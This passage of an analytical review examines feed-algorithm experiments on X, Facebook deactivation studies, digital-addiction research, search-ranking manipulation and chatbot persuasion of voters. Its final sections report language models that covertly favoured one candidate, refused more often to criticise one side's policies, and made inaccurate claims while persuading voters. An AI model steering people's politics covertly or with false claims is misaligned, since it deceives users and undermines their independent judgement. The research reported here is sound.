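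This could explain why studies that only switch an algorithm off find no effect. Suppose X's algorithm once moved a woman's views by 0.12 standard deviations and led her to follow five activists. Two years later, researchers switch her to the chronological feed, which still shows her the activists' posts, and her views don't change. A man with the same history stays on the algorithm, and his views don't change either. The researchers find no difference between the two, even though the algorithm influenced both.

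If the original effect was E and a share r of it survives the switch, then:

measured effect of switching off = −(1 − r) × E

If E = 0.12 and r = 0.75, the measured effect is −0.03, and detecting it would take about 17,400 people per group by the first section's formula. The result from X is compatible with r being this high. The published P value gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching the algorithm off. If long-time users had once moved by 0.12, then at least about three-quarters of that shift survived seven weeks without the algorithm.

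That wouldn't mean their views had changed for good, because the activists' posts kept arriving. The woman might drift back to her old views if she unfollowed all five.

### How far the asymmetry can be trusted

The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by 0.12, far outside the interval for switching off. But the size of the switch-on effect is uncertain. About 600 people switched the algorithm on and about 600 kept it off, and some of the individual results are only just distinguishable from zero. The interval for conservative policy priorities runs from 0.02 to 0.20, and the interval for views on the Trump investigations runs from 0.01 to 0.16.

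A comparison with that much uncertainty would usually detect only effects of about 0.12 or larger, so the true effect may well be smaller than the estimate. The estimate is also large for this kind of research. A referee of Brady's *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), a feed experiment on Bluesky, noted that field studies of algorithms usually find effects on attitudes much smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The referee cited a study of 17,635 people that estimated an effect of 0.03 to 0.06 on affective polarisation, one of the larger effects in the literature.

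The more serious problem is that the researchers tested the two switches on different kinds of people. People had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People who choose to turn an algorithm off may also react differently from others when it is turned back on.

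The table offers some support for their account. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. For instance, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second had an unfavourable view of Zelensky. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts people's views once and they then stay the same. But self-selection could also explain the match, because nobody originally assigned the long-time users to the algorithm.

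Calling this the effect of "initial exposure", as the study does, is also questionable, because many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before. The platform introduced it in 2016 and made it the default. If the algorithm's influence lasts, these people should already have shown it when the study began. Perhaps the earlier influence had faded, which would mean the effect is less persistent than the study suggests. Or perhaps the algorithm had changed since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

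A direct test would start with people on the chronological feed, switch the algorithm on for a random half, and some weeks later switch it off again for a random half of those. Gauthier and colleagues didn't do this. Their evidence on followed accounts partly makes up for it, but that evidence comes from smaller groups. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers see which accounts they followed. Only 599 people in the whole study ran the browser extension at the end, and probably about a quarter of those had started on the chronological feed.

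Demand effects seem a less likely explanation because participants, although they knew which feed they were using, would have had to guess that researchers expected the algorithm to make them view Zelensky less favourably. Dropout doesn't seem to explain the results either. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave the study (22.7% compared with 20.9%), but the conclusions held when the researchers allowed for this.

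Even if the asymmetry on X is real, it may not explain the null results on Facebook and Instagram. Both teams measured affective polarisation, and on X it didn't change when the algorithm was switched on or off. Switching the algorithm on did change views about policy priorities and current news, which may be easier to influence over a few weeks. The algorithms also differed in that X's increased political content compared with a chronological feed, while Facebook's reduced it. Finding out whether Meta's algorithm had already changed people's views before 2020 would have required switching it on for people who weren't using it.

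The size and direction of the effect on X also depended on what its algorithm promoted in the summer of 2023, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. An algorithm that promoted liberal activists might have shifted users' views the other way, and one that promoted both sides might have had little average effect even if it influenced many users.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

Changing the whole feed alters many things at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version in *Science*, 2025) tests the effect of changing only people's exposure to hostile political posts. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a server, where a language model flagged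 political posts that showed at least four of eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for partisan violence. It flagged about a tenth of the posts people saw.

After three days without changes, the extension re-ranked the feed for a week. In one experiment it pushed the flagged posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones that matched the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) in short surveys inside the feed and in a survey the day after the study ended.

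| | Less hostile content | More hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts moved per person per day | 85 down | 11 up |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects after the study with about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Those feelings change by less than a degree a year, which is partly why the comparison sounds dramatic. Both intervals also come very close to zero. It is a little surprising that the two effects are similar in size, because the extension pushed down far more posts than it added, but the estimates are so uncertain that one effect could really be several times larger than the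 other.

Most participants (74%) said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes demand effects less likely. The changes in anger had disappeared by the final survey. The changes in warmth were still there the next day, but nobody measured them after that, so the experiment can't show whether they lasted longer.

Pushing down hostile posts had a measurable effect, unlike switching off the whole algorithm in the other experiments. One possible reason is that the extension pushed these posts down regardless of who wrote them. Someone who followed an activist would therefore see fewer of that activist's hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed would keep showing them. The outcomes also differed. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings towards the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found effects on attitudes to policy and news.

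*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach for six months around the 2024 election. Its extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, applying one of five methods to each person in the treatment group. Some methods moved constructive posts up, and one added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the five methods reduced affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit but rose by about 20 seconds a day on X.

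The effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant, and it was one of ten main outcomes. If the outcomes were independent and none had changed, chance would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used their phones had little exposure to the change.

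All these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while everyone else kept posting for an audience that the usual algorithm selected. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that people had a worse view of the other party immediately after reading tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed. It also points out that algorithms may influence attitudes indirectly by rewarding some kinds of posts, so that people write more of them. Those posts would reach both the treatment and control groups, so comparing the two would miss that part of the effect.

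## Paying people to leave social media: opinions and habit

Deactivation experiments take people off the platform, whereas the feed experiments changed what it showed them. Researchers pay a random group of users to close their accounts for several weeks, then compare their views, mood and later use with those of people they paid to leave only briefly or not at all. The results apply only to people who would leave for the amount offered.

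### Facebook before the 2018 midterms

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, until just after the November 2018 elections. The main analysis covers 1,661 people who named less than $102. The researchers paid 580 of them, chosen at random, $102 to deactivate and offered the others nothing. In regular checks of public profile pages, the paid group's accounts were deactivated 90% of the time.

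Leaving social media freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They did not switch to other news sources. Their score on an index of news knowledge and attention to news fell by 0.19 standard deviations. Scores on the news quiz fell only slightly, by 0.14 of a question from an average of 7.26 out of 10.

An index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations among people who left, but part of the fall came from a change in the news they saw. The component that changed most was how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other's. Without that component, the estimate is smaller and no longer statistically significant. Opinions on policy did move closer together, with a gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican of 1.35 standard deviations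 among people who had left, compared with 1.47 among those who had stayed. Hostility towards the other party didn't detectably change.

Leaving Facebook raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. When Allcott and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users before the experiment, wellbeing was about 0.23 standard deviations lower for an increase in use as large as the reduction caused by leaving. Self-selection could explain much of the gap between the two estimates, since lonely or unhappy people may spend more time on Facebook.

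### Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger version with Meta for *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. The experiment covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five more weeks away.

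The table shows the effects of leaving, in standard deviations except in the last two rows. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | −0.028 to 0.050 |
| Affective polarisation | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
| Polarisation over policy | Within ±0.04 | Within ±0.04 |
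| Turnout | Within ±1.6 points | Within ±1.6 points |
| Vote (1 for Trump, −1 for Biden, 0 otherwise) | −0.026 (−0.046 to −0.005) | −0.012 to 0.034 |

Only the two effects on participation met the study's standard for significance. They came mainly from people posting less about politics and signing fewer online petitions. People without a Facebook account can't post there, so the drop is partly a direct result of leaving and doesn't necessarily mean that people cared less about politics.

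The small effect on knowledge combines two changes that partly offset each other. People who left Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at recognising recent news events. They may also have become better at telling true statements from false ones in circulation, such as the claim that millions of ballots were fraudulent, but that effect was not statistically significant.

The estimated effect on votes, if it is right, would matter in a close election. It is equivalent to 1.3% of participants switching from Trump to Biden. (Allcott and colleagues write 1.3% of Trump voters, but the arithmetic requires 1.3% of everyone.) The P value was 0.015, which would normally count as significant, but adjusting for the number of tests raised it to 0.076, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers had set in advance for adjusted values. Another reason to doubt the estimate is that participants'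 opinion of Trump hardly changed. From that small change, the researchers would have expected less than a third of the estimated effect on votes.

The 2018 experiment found that polarisation over policy fell by 0.10 standard deviations, which is well outside the range for 2020. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people were saturated with political news from other sources during a presidential campaign, or because of the choice of issues. The earlier estimate came from a much smaller sample, so it may have been too high.

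In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among the 2020 participants who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 moves the median person to about the 52nd percentile. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but these comparisons were exploratory. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It pools the result with those of earlier studies and estimates an average gain in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations.

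### What people lose when they leave

A person who closes a Facebook account loses friends' posts, groups, news links, advertisements and the algorithm that orders them, so the experiments can't separate the effects of each. People who left may have known less about the news because they missed articles that friends had shared, which they would still have seen in a chronological feed. If the algorithm made people more hostile and friends made them less hostile, the two effects could also cancel out.

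People who left a platform spent some of that time on other apps, so the experiments don't compare a platform with nothing. In 2020, people who left Facebook spent about 11 more minutes a day on Instagram, other social apps and news apps, which replaced about a quarter of the time that the control group spent in the Facebook app. For people who left Instagram, the share was more than half. Two limits of the feed experiments also apply here: participants' friends stayed on the platform, and a few weeks away might not undo years of influence.

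### Demand after the payments stopped

Besides influencing people's opinions, a platform may make them want to use it more. If Facebook has this effect, people should want to use it less after a period away.

About a month after the 2018 experiment ended, people who had left reported using the Facebook app for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 23%. That figure relies heavily on people's own estimates. Among iPhone users who read the number off their phone's settings, the drop was only 8% and could have been due to chance. The 2020 experiment provides better evidence because it used Meta's records of how long people spent on the platforms. From the end of that experiment until late December, people who had been away spent 23% less time on Facebook and 15% less on Instagram than the control groups.

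In 2018, Allcott and colleagues also measured whether a month away from Facebook made people value it less. In October, just after the payment offers, they asked both groups how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a second four-week period. They asked again in November, when one group had been away for a month. That group's price fell by $14 to $18 relative to the other's, or up to about 14%. People who expected to miss Facebook less after a month away should already have named a lower price in October, so the later fall reflects a change they had not foreseen.

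Anchoring may have exaggerated the fall in prices. People who had just seen an offer of $102 named much higher prices for the second period than for the first, and some of their comments suggested that the offer had influenced them. If that influence had weakened by November, their prices would have fallen even if their opinion of Facebook had not changed.

Lower demand doesn't by itself show a change in taste. One participant wrote that time away from Facebook had allowed a return to reading and playing the piano. That person may have learned something new about the alternatives, that an evening at the piano was better than one on Facebook. Someone else may have lost the habit of reaching for the phone at the bus stop. Both would use Facebook less, but under the first section's test, only the second person is a good candidate for a changed preference.

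### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how long such changes last. In spring 2020 they installed software on the Android phones of about 2,000 American adults to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

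During those weeks, the payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped (34% of the original reduction) and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that (21%). We would expect this from habit formation, in which using something now makes people want to use it more later.

Participants predicted fairly accurately that the reduction would last. But they hardly cut their use in the three weeks before the payments began, even though a weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn. The researchers conclude that people know about their habits but largely ignore them when making decisions.

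A second random assignment gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people could restrict themselves before they were tempted. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. In the last three weeks, 78% of these participants still had limits low enough to restrict their usual use. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. This is good evidence that many people use these apps more than they would choose in advance, although about half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, and the researchers think offering the tool without this guidance would have had less effect.

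### From 24 minutes to 31% of use

The most widely quotable result of *Digital Addiction* is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. To reach it, Allcott and colleagues describe habit as a stock that past use builds up and that wears away with time. Each period lasts three weeks:

next period's stock = ρ × (current stock + current use)

In the simpler version of their model, a larger stock raises use directly:

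use = h × stock + everything else

Here ρ is the share of the stock that survives to the next period, and h is the extra use that each unit of stock produces. "Everything else" includes temptation and any payment for staying away.

We can estimate both ρ and h from the payment experiment. Cutting use by 56 minutes lowers the next period's stock by 56ρ and its use by 56ρh. The measured reduction in use was 19 minutes, so ρh is about 0.34. One period later, the stock is lower by ρ × (56ρ + 19), and use is lower by h times that amount. The measured reduction was 12 minutes, so ρ is about 0.3 and h is about 1.15.

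If use is steady from one period to the next, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43, times use. Multiplying by h shows that habit accounts for about 49% of use. Anything that permanently lowers the other 51% will therefore lower total use by about twice as much, because the habit shrinks as well. In its first three weeks, the limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes:

long-run reduction = 24.3 / 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

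Participants had started at 153 minutes a day, and 48 is 31% of that.

The experiment measured the 24 minutes, but the doubling depends on the model. It holds only if habits respond to a time limit as they do to a payment, and if the stock of habit keeps wearing away by the same rule for months. The model also assumes that the tool worked only by removing temptation, and that it removed all temptation.

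The experiment contradicted the model's prediction that the limits would reduce use by more over time as people's habits weakened. With the estimated values of ρ and h, the reduction would have grown from 24 minutes in the first three weeks to about 33, 38 and 42 in the following periods. Instead it shrank slightly, and in the last week it was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people gradually lost the motivation to use the tool, or that habits respond differently to limits and payments.

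Without the doubling, self-control problems would account for about 16% of use. The researchers consider 31% a cautious estimate because people could override most limits after a delay, so the tool probably didn't remove all temptation. Most of their alternative calculations gave higher figures, but those also assume that habit enlarges the effect, which the 12 weeks of data do not support.

Even the measured persistence could have several causes. Allcott and colleagues mention things people learn and later forget, friendships that weaken when people neglect them, and cues that trigger use automatically. The stock in the equation could represent any of these, so a change in it, like a change in musical skill in Stigler and Becker's model, doesn't show whether tastes have changed.

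### Users who would rather everyone left

People may also keep using a platform because everyone they know does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The table shows current users' average answers.

| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
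| Only the student | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student, after the researchers have asked other participants to leave for pay | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants at the university, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users preferred that everyone leave, even without payment. The difference between the first and last rows is the cost of being left out. On average, TikTok users valued leaving alone at $55 less than staying, and everyone leaving at $24 more than staying, so that cost is $79.

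This pattern can occur without any change in taste. A student can consistently rank a campus without TikTok first, using it along with everyone else second, and being the only one without it last. Because other students use TikTok, she can't have her first choice, so she uses it too. Demand for a platform is therefore poor evidence that people like it, or that using it has made them like it.

The students' choices could have real consequences, but the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so doubt that it would happen probably doesn't explain the result.

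The exact shares are less certain because, as with Slovic's gamblers, the answer depends on how researchers ask. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the app when asked directly, while 60% put a negative price on its existence. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57% against 46%. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of map apps, so the pricing method doesn't make every app look unwanted.

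### Addictive features and the courts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, was the first of thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction to reach trial. In the policy brief *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) cite the verdict and argue that regulators and courts need to distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. Both kinds increase use, but people choosing in advance would want to avoid the addictive ones.

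The experiment can't show which features belong in which group, because the payments and limits applied to whole apps. It also took place before short videos had spread across the platforms, and it included nobody under 18. To test autoplay or endless scrolling, researchers would have to remove that feature for randomly chosen users while keeping those users' friends, news and recommendations the same. They could then restore the feature and see whether those users still used the app less.

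## Slanted search rankings and chatbots that favour a candidate

During two recent US elections, Google showed strong Democrats and strong Republicans similar news. But a ranking that is the same for everyone can still favour one candidate. To find out how much that could matter, researchers built a search engine whose rankings they could slant. More recently, researchers have had voters talk to chatbots that favour one side.

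### A search engine with a favourite

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with a mock search engine called Kadoodle. The 4,556 participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to look through 30 real search results, spread over five pages, before answering the same questions again.

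Everyone in an experiment could open the same 30 web pages, and only the order differed. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to one candidate to most favourable to the other. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. As on real search engines, people mostly clicked on results near the top. In some experiments the researchers disguised the slant by swapping the third result with the 28th, so that the first page of results included one that favoured the other candidate.

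Each of the first three experiments had 102 participants from the San Diego area. The fourth had 2,100 from across the United States, recruited on Mechanical Turk. All four used the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, because Americans were unlikely to have an opinion about it. The fifth took place in India during the 2014 national election, with 2,150 undecided voters. Each participant saw rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no neutral control group.

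### What "vote manipulation power" measures

Epstein and Robertson reported their results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who favoured the promoted candidate before searching and x′ is the number who did afterwards, both totalled across the groups that saw slanted rankings. In the large American experiment, 1,400 people saw a slanted ranking. Of these, 701 favoured the promoted candidate beforehand and 961 did afterwards, so VMP was 260/701, or 37.1%. Support for the promoted candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, or by 18.6 percentage points, so the VMP figure doesn't mean that 37% of voters changed sides.

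The difference between the two figures is greater when a candidate starts with little support, as the results from India show.

| Promoted candidate | Group size | Supporters before | Supporters after | Rise in support (points) | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi | 709 | 115 | 144 | 4.1 | 25% |
| Kejriwal | 688 | 183 | 199 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Modi | 753 | 430 | 462 | 4.2 | 7% |
| All three | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 3.6 | 10.6% |

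Gandhi and Modi gained almost the same share of their groups, but Gandhi's VMP is more than three times as high because he started with fewer supporters. The experiment also had no control group, so the rankings can only be compared with each other. Each candidate did about 5 to 7 points better when the ranking favoured him than when it favoured a rival.

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticised VMP in *Watching the watchers*. She prefers to say that the Indian rankings shifted 2% to 4% of all participants, or 3% to 10% of those who had first favoured someone else. She also objects that VMP adds up shifts towards rival candidates, when a real manipulation would help only one of them.

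That second objection goes too far when there are only two candidates. If support starts out evenly split, VMP equals the change in the promoted candidate's lead, because each voter who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other. The American participants began almost exactly evenly split and ended with 961 for the promoted candidate and 439 for the other, a lead of 37 points. Epstein and Robertson could therefore reasonably use VMP to estimate what lead a slanted ranking might overturn. But they were wrong to describe it as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which was about half as large in this experiment.

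Zweig also points out that they made little use of the control group, in which Gillard's support rose by 6.3 points. The web pages may have made a better case for her. Subtracting that rise gives a gain of 18.3 points for Gillard and 18.9 for Abbott, so the average effect still holds.

Two other widely quoted figures rest on much weaker evidence. The first, a shift of up to 80% in some groups, comes from moderate Republicans in the American experiment. Epstein and Robertson examined many overlapping groups, and some would have shown extreme results by chance. The published margin of error implies that only about 20 moderate Republicans had favoured the promoted candidate before searching. Zweig traces the second, a shift of "20% or more", to the Indian experiment. The researchers there raised VMP from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who had moved away from the promoted candidate.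 They reasoned that a search company could avoid showing such people the slanted ranking, but they identified these people only after seeing how they reacted to it.

Few participants seemed to notice the slant. In the large American experiment, 91.4% showed no awareness of it, and in India 99.5% showed none. However, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, and they acknowledge that this question probably missed some who had noticed. The 120 Americans who did mention bias moved at least as far as the others, but the group was too small to show whether they moved further.

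### From Kadoodle to Google

The Americans knew almost nothing about the Australian candidates, rating their familiarity at 1.9 out of 10 on average. Many probably had no settled preference to change, and their first answer may have been little more than a guess based on two short biographies. Those who said they knew the candidates better had a VMP of 19.3%, half that of the rest. Epstein and Robertson ran the Indian experiment partly to answer this objection. The effect still appeared among people who knew the candidates well, but it was much smaller.

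Kadoodle was also participants' only source of information during the experiment, because the researchers had disabled the links on its web pages. Voters in a real campaign also hear from friends, news outlets and the rival candidate. The researchers made the slant about as strong as they could with the pages they had. A real ranking that put one or two extra favourable articles near the top would presumably have less effect.

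Epstein and Robertson reply that candidates can answer a rival's advertisement but can't counter a ranking controlled by one dominant company, and that voters may see a slanted ranking many times before an election. These are good reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't show that any real search engine is slanted. Communications of the ACM quoted Google as saying that it makes no ranking changes specific to elections or candidates. That wouldn't rule out an unintended slant, which Epstein and Robertson also consider possible.

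Epstein has since used his formula to estimate how many votes Google shifted in 2016. According to The Daily Signal's *4 Things to Know About Trump's New Voter Fraud Claim*, the estimate relied on a sample of 95 voters, and Google called it inaccurate. The estimate also assumes that a slant has the same effect in a real campaign as on Kadoodle, so even a perfect record of those voters' search results wouldn't justify it.

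Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, list 13 full or partial replications of the original finding. Seven are by other teams, including studies of search results about vaccination and medical treatments. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment with topics other than elections. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that the order of search results can influence people who are still making up their minds. The size of the effect on voters in a real election is much less certain.

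### Repeated searches and spoken answers

Epstein and colleagues tested whether the effect builds up by having some participants search three times instead of once. Each new search repeated some results and added others with the same slant. In May 2016 they recruited people who had not decided how to vote in that year's presidential election, and they analysed the answers of 528. Participants rated their familiarity with Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump at about 8 out of 10.

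Among the 176 people who searched three times with a slanted ranking, VMP (the percentage increase in the promoted candidate's supporters) was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. These figures imply that the candidate began with 84 supporters and had gained a total of 12, 17 and 19 after the successive searches, which is about 7, 10 and 11 percentage points of the whole group. Epstein and colleagues describe repeated exposure as additive, but most of the gain after the first search came from the second. All three searches took place in one sitting, and participants answered the same questions after each, which may have made the study's purpose easier to guess. The researchers also say that their results don't show how long the effects last.

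Voice assistants usually give one answer instead of a list. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether biased answers from a simulated version of Amazon's Alexa could shift voting preferences. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 43.8% after one biased answer and 65.8% after six, while the share of people who suspected bias rose from 4.9% to 40.7%.

In the 2025 study, three rounds of biased answers from a simulated Alexa raised VMP from 72.1% to 91.2% and then 98.6%. With two candidates and random assignment, about half of participants should favour the promoted candidate at the start, so a 98.6% increase means almost everyone ended up choosing that candidate. But the candidates, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, were again Australian, and the researchers had excluded anyone who knew much about them. It isn't surprising that Americans chose the candidate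 a voice assistant praised if they had never heard of either.

Adding a biased answer box above a slanted list of search results made less difference. VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But people clicked on fewer results when they saw the box (3.35 instead of 4.25), perhaps because they had already found what they wanted to know in it.

### Chatbots with political leanings

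Like a slanted ranking, a chatbot could influence voters even when nobody has asked it to persuade them. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) asked each of 18 language models 100 times to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Sixteen chose Biden every time. The models also declined to describe the negative effects of Biden's policies 35.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for Trump's.

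The researchers then recruited 935 registered American voters while Biden was still the expected Democratic nominee. Of these, 695 exchanged five messages with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo about the candidates' policies. The models had no instructions to change anyone's mind, but all three tended to favour Biden. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the two candidates to show how far they leaned towards each.

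The average share given to Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. The models raised Biden's share by 1.5 points (Llama 3) to 2.3 points (GPT-4) compared with a control group of 240 people who wrote about political topics without talking to a chatbot. The researchers describe the control group as additional data collected to check their first results, so assignment to it may not have been fully random. The groups were similar in demographics and initial views, however.

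Almost all the movement came from people who didn't already support Biden:

| Initial view | Biden's share before | Biden's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Trump supporters | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 54.2 |
| Biden supporters | 93.1 | 93.1 |

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. That sounds much larger than a shift of 1.6 points, partly because they counted anyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a full vote for that candidate. A neutral voter who moved from 50 to 55 therefore added a full vote to Biden's total.

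The models' leanings may not have caused the shift. No participant talked to a neutral model or one that favoured Trump. GPT-4, which had the weakest leaning, also produced the largest effect compared with the control group. Neutral voters did move further when the model's answers favoured Biden more strongly, but Trump supporters did not. Some of them complained about bias and became more favourable to Trump.

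### Slants assigned at random

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions produced the slant, and participants didn't know that the model might be biased. Participants had to send the model at least three messages in each task.

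One task concerned obscure policies, such as covenant marriage (a marriage that is harder to end) and the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Most people began by asking the chatbot what the policy was. On topics that conservatives usually support, the conservative model raised Democrats' support compared with the neutral model, and the liberal model lowered support in both parties. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative model moved members of both parties against the policy, and the odds that a person moved further in a conservative direction were about four times as high as with the neutral model.

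On those liberal topics, the liberal model had no detectable effect beyond that of the neutral model, which had already moved both parties in a liberal direction and left less room for a further shift. A neutral model can be a misleading baseline because it may also influence people's views.

In the other task, participants imagined being a mayor dividing spare money between four services. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and then made a final decision. The table shows how the average plan changed, in percentage points of the budget, when people talked to a model slanted towards the other political side.

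| Service | Democrats with conservative model | Republicans with liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

In both cases, participants moved about 8% of the budget from their first plans towards the other party's priorities. Most of these changes also differed significantly from those in the neutral group. The models used similar persuasion techniques, but the conservative model's messages emphasised safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal model's emphasised equality and vulnerable residents.

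About 54% of people who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and they seemed to be influenced about as much as those who did not. The study was too small to rule out that noticing the bias gave some protection. It also measured only immediate effects, and the budget was imaginary, so people may have accepted suggestions that they would reject if their own school might lose funding.

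A model's slant can also depend on the topic. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul and Ibrahim, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters, judges and legislators. The models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset strongly conservative ones on others. In a preregistered experiment, voters who discussed an issue with a model moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. Testing only a chatbot's overall position could therefore miss a slant on the issue a voter asks about.

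### Chatbots told to win votes

Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). Another experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. The conversations were brief, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

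In the United States, Trump supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. The researchers judged these effects larger than those of typical video advertisements. Part of the shift remained in a follow-up survey more than a month later.

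Nature Asia (2025) reported that arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. The models relied heavily on facts and evidence, but some of their claims were wrong. In all three countries, the models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting their opponents. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that this happened even though the models had instructions to be truthful. They suggest that gaps in the models' information could lead them to spread more errors when supporting one side.

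Many of the voters may therefore have changed their minds because they acquired new beliefs, some of them false. Under the first section's test, this isn't a changed preference. The same applies to someone who reads only the pages at the top of a slanted ranking.

### How well voters knew the candidates

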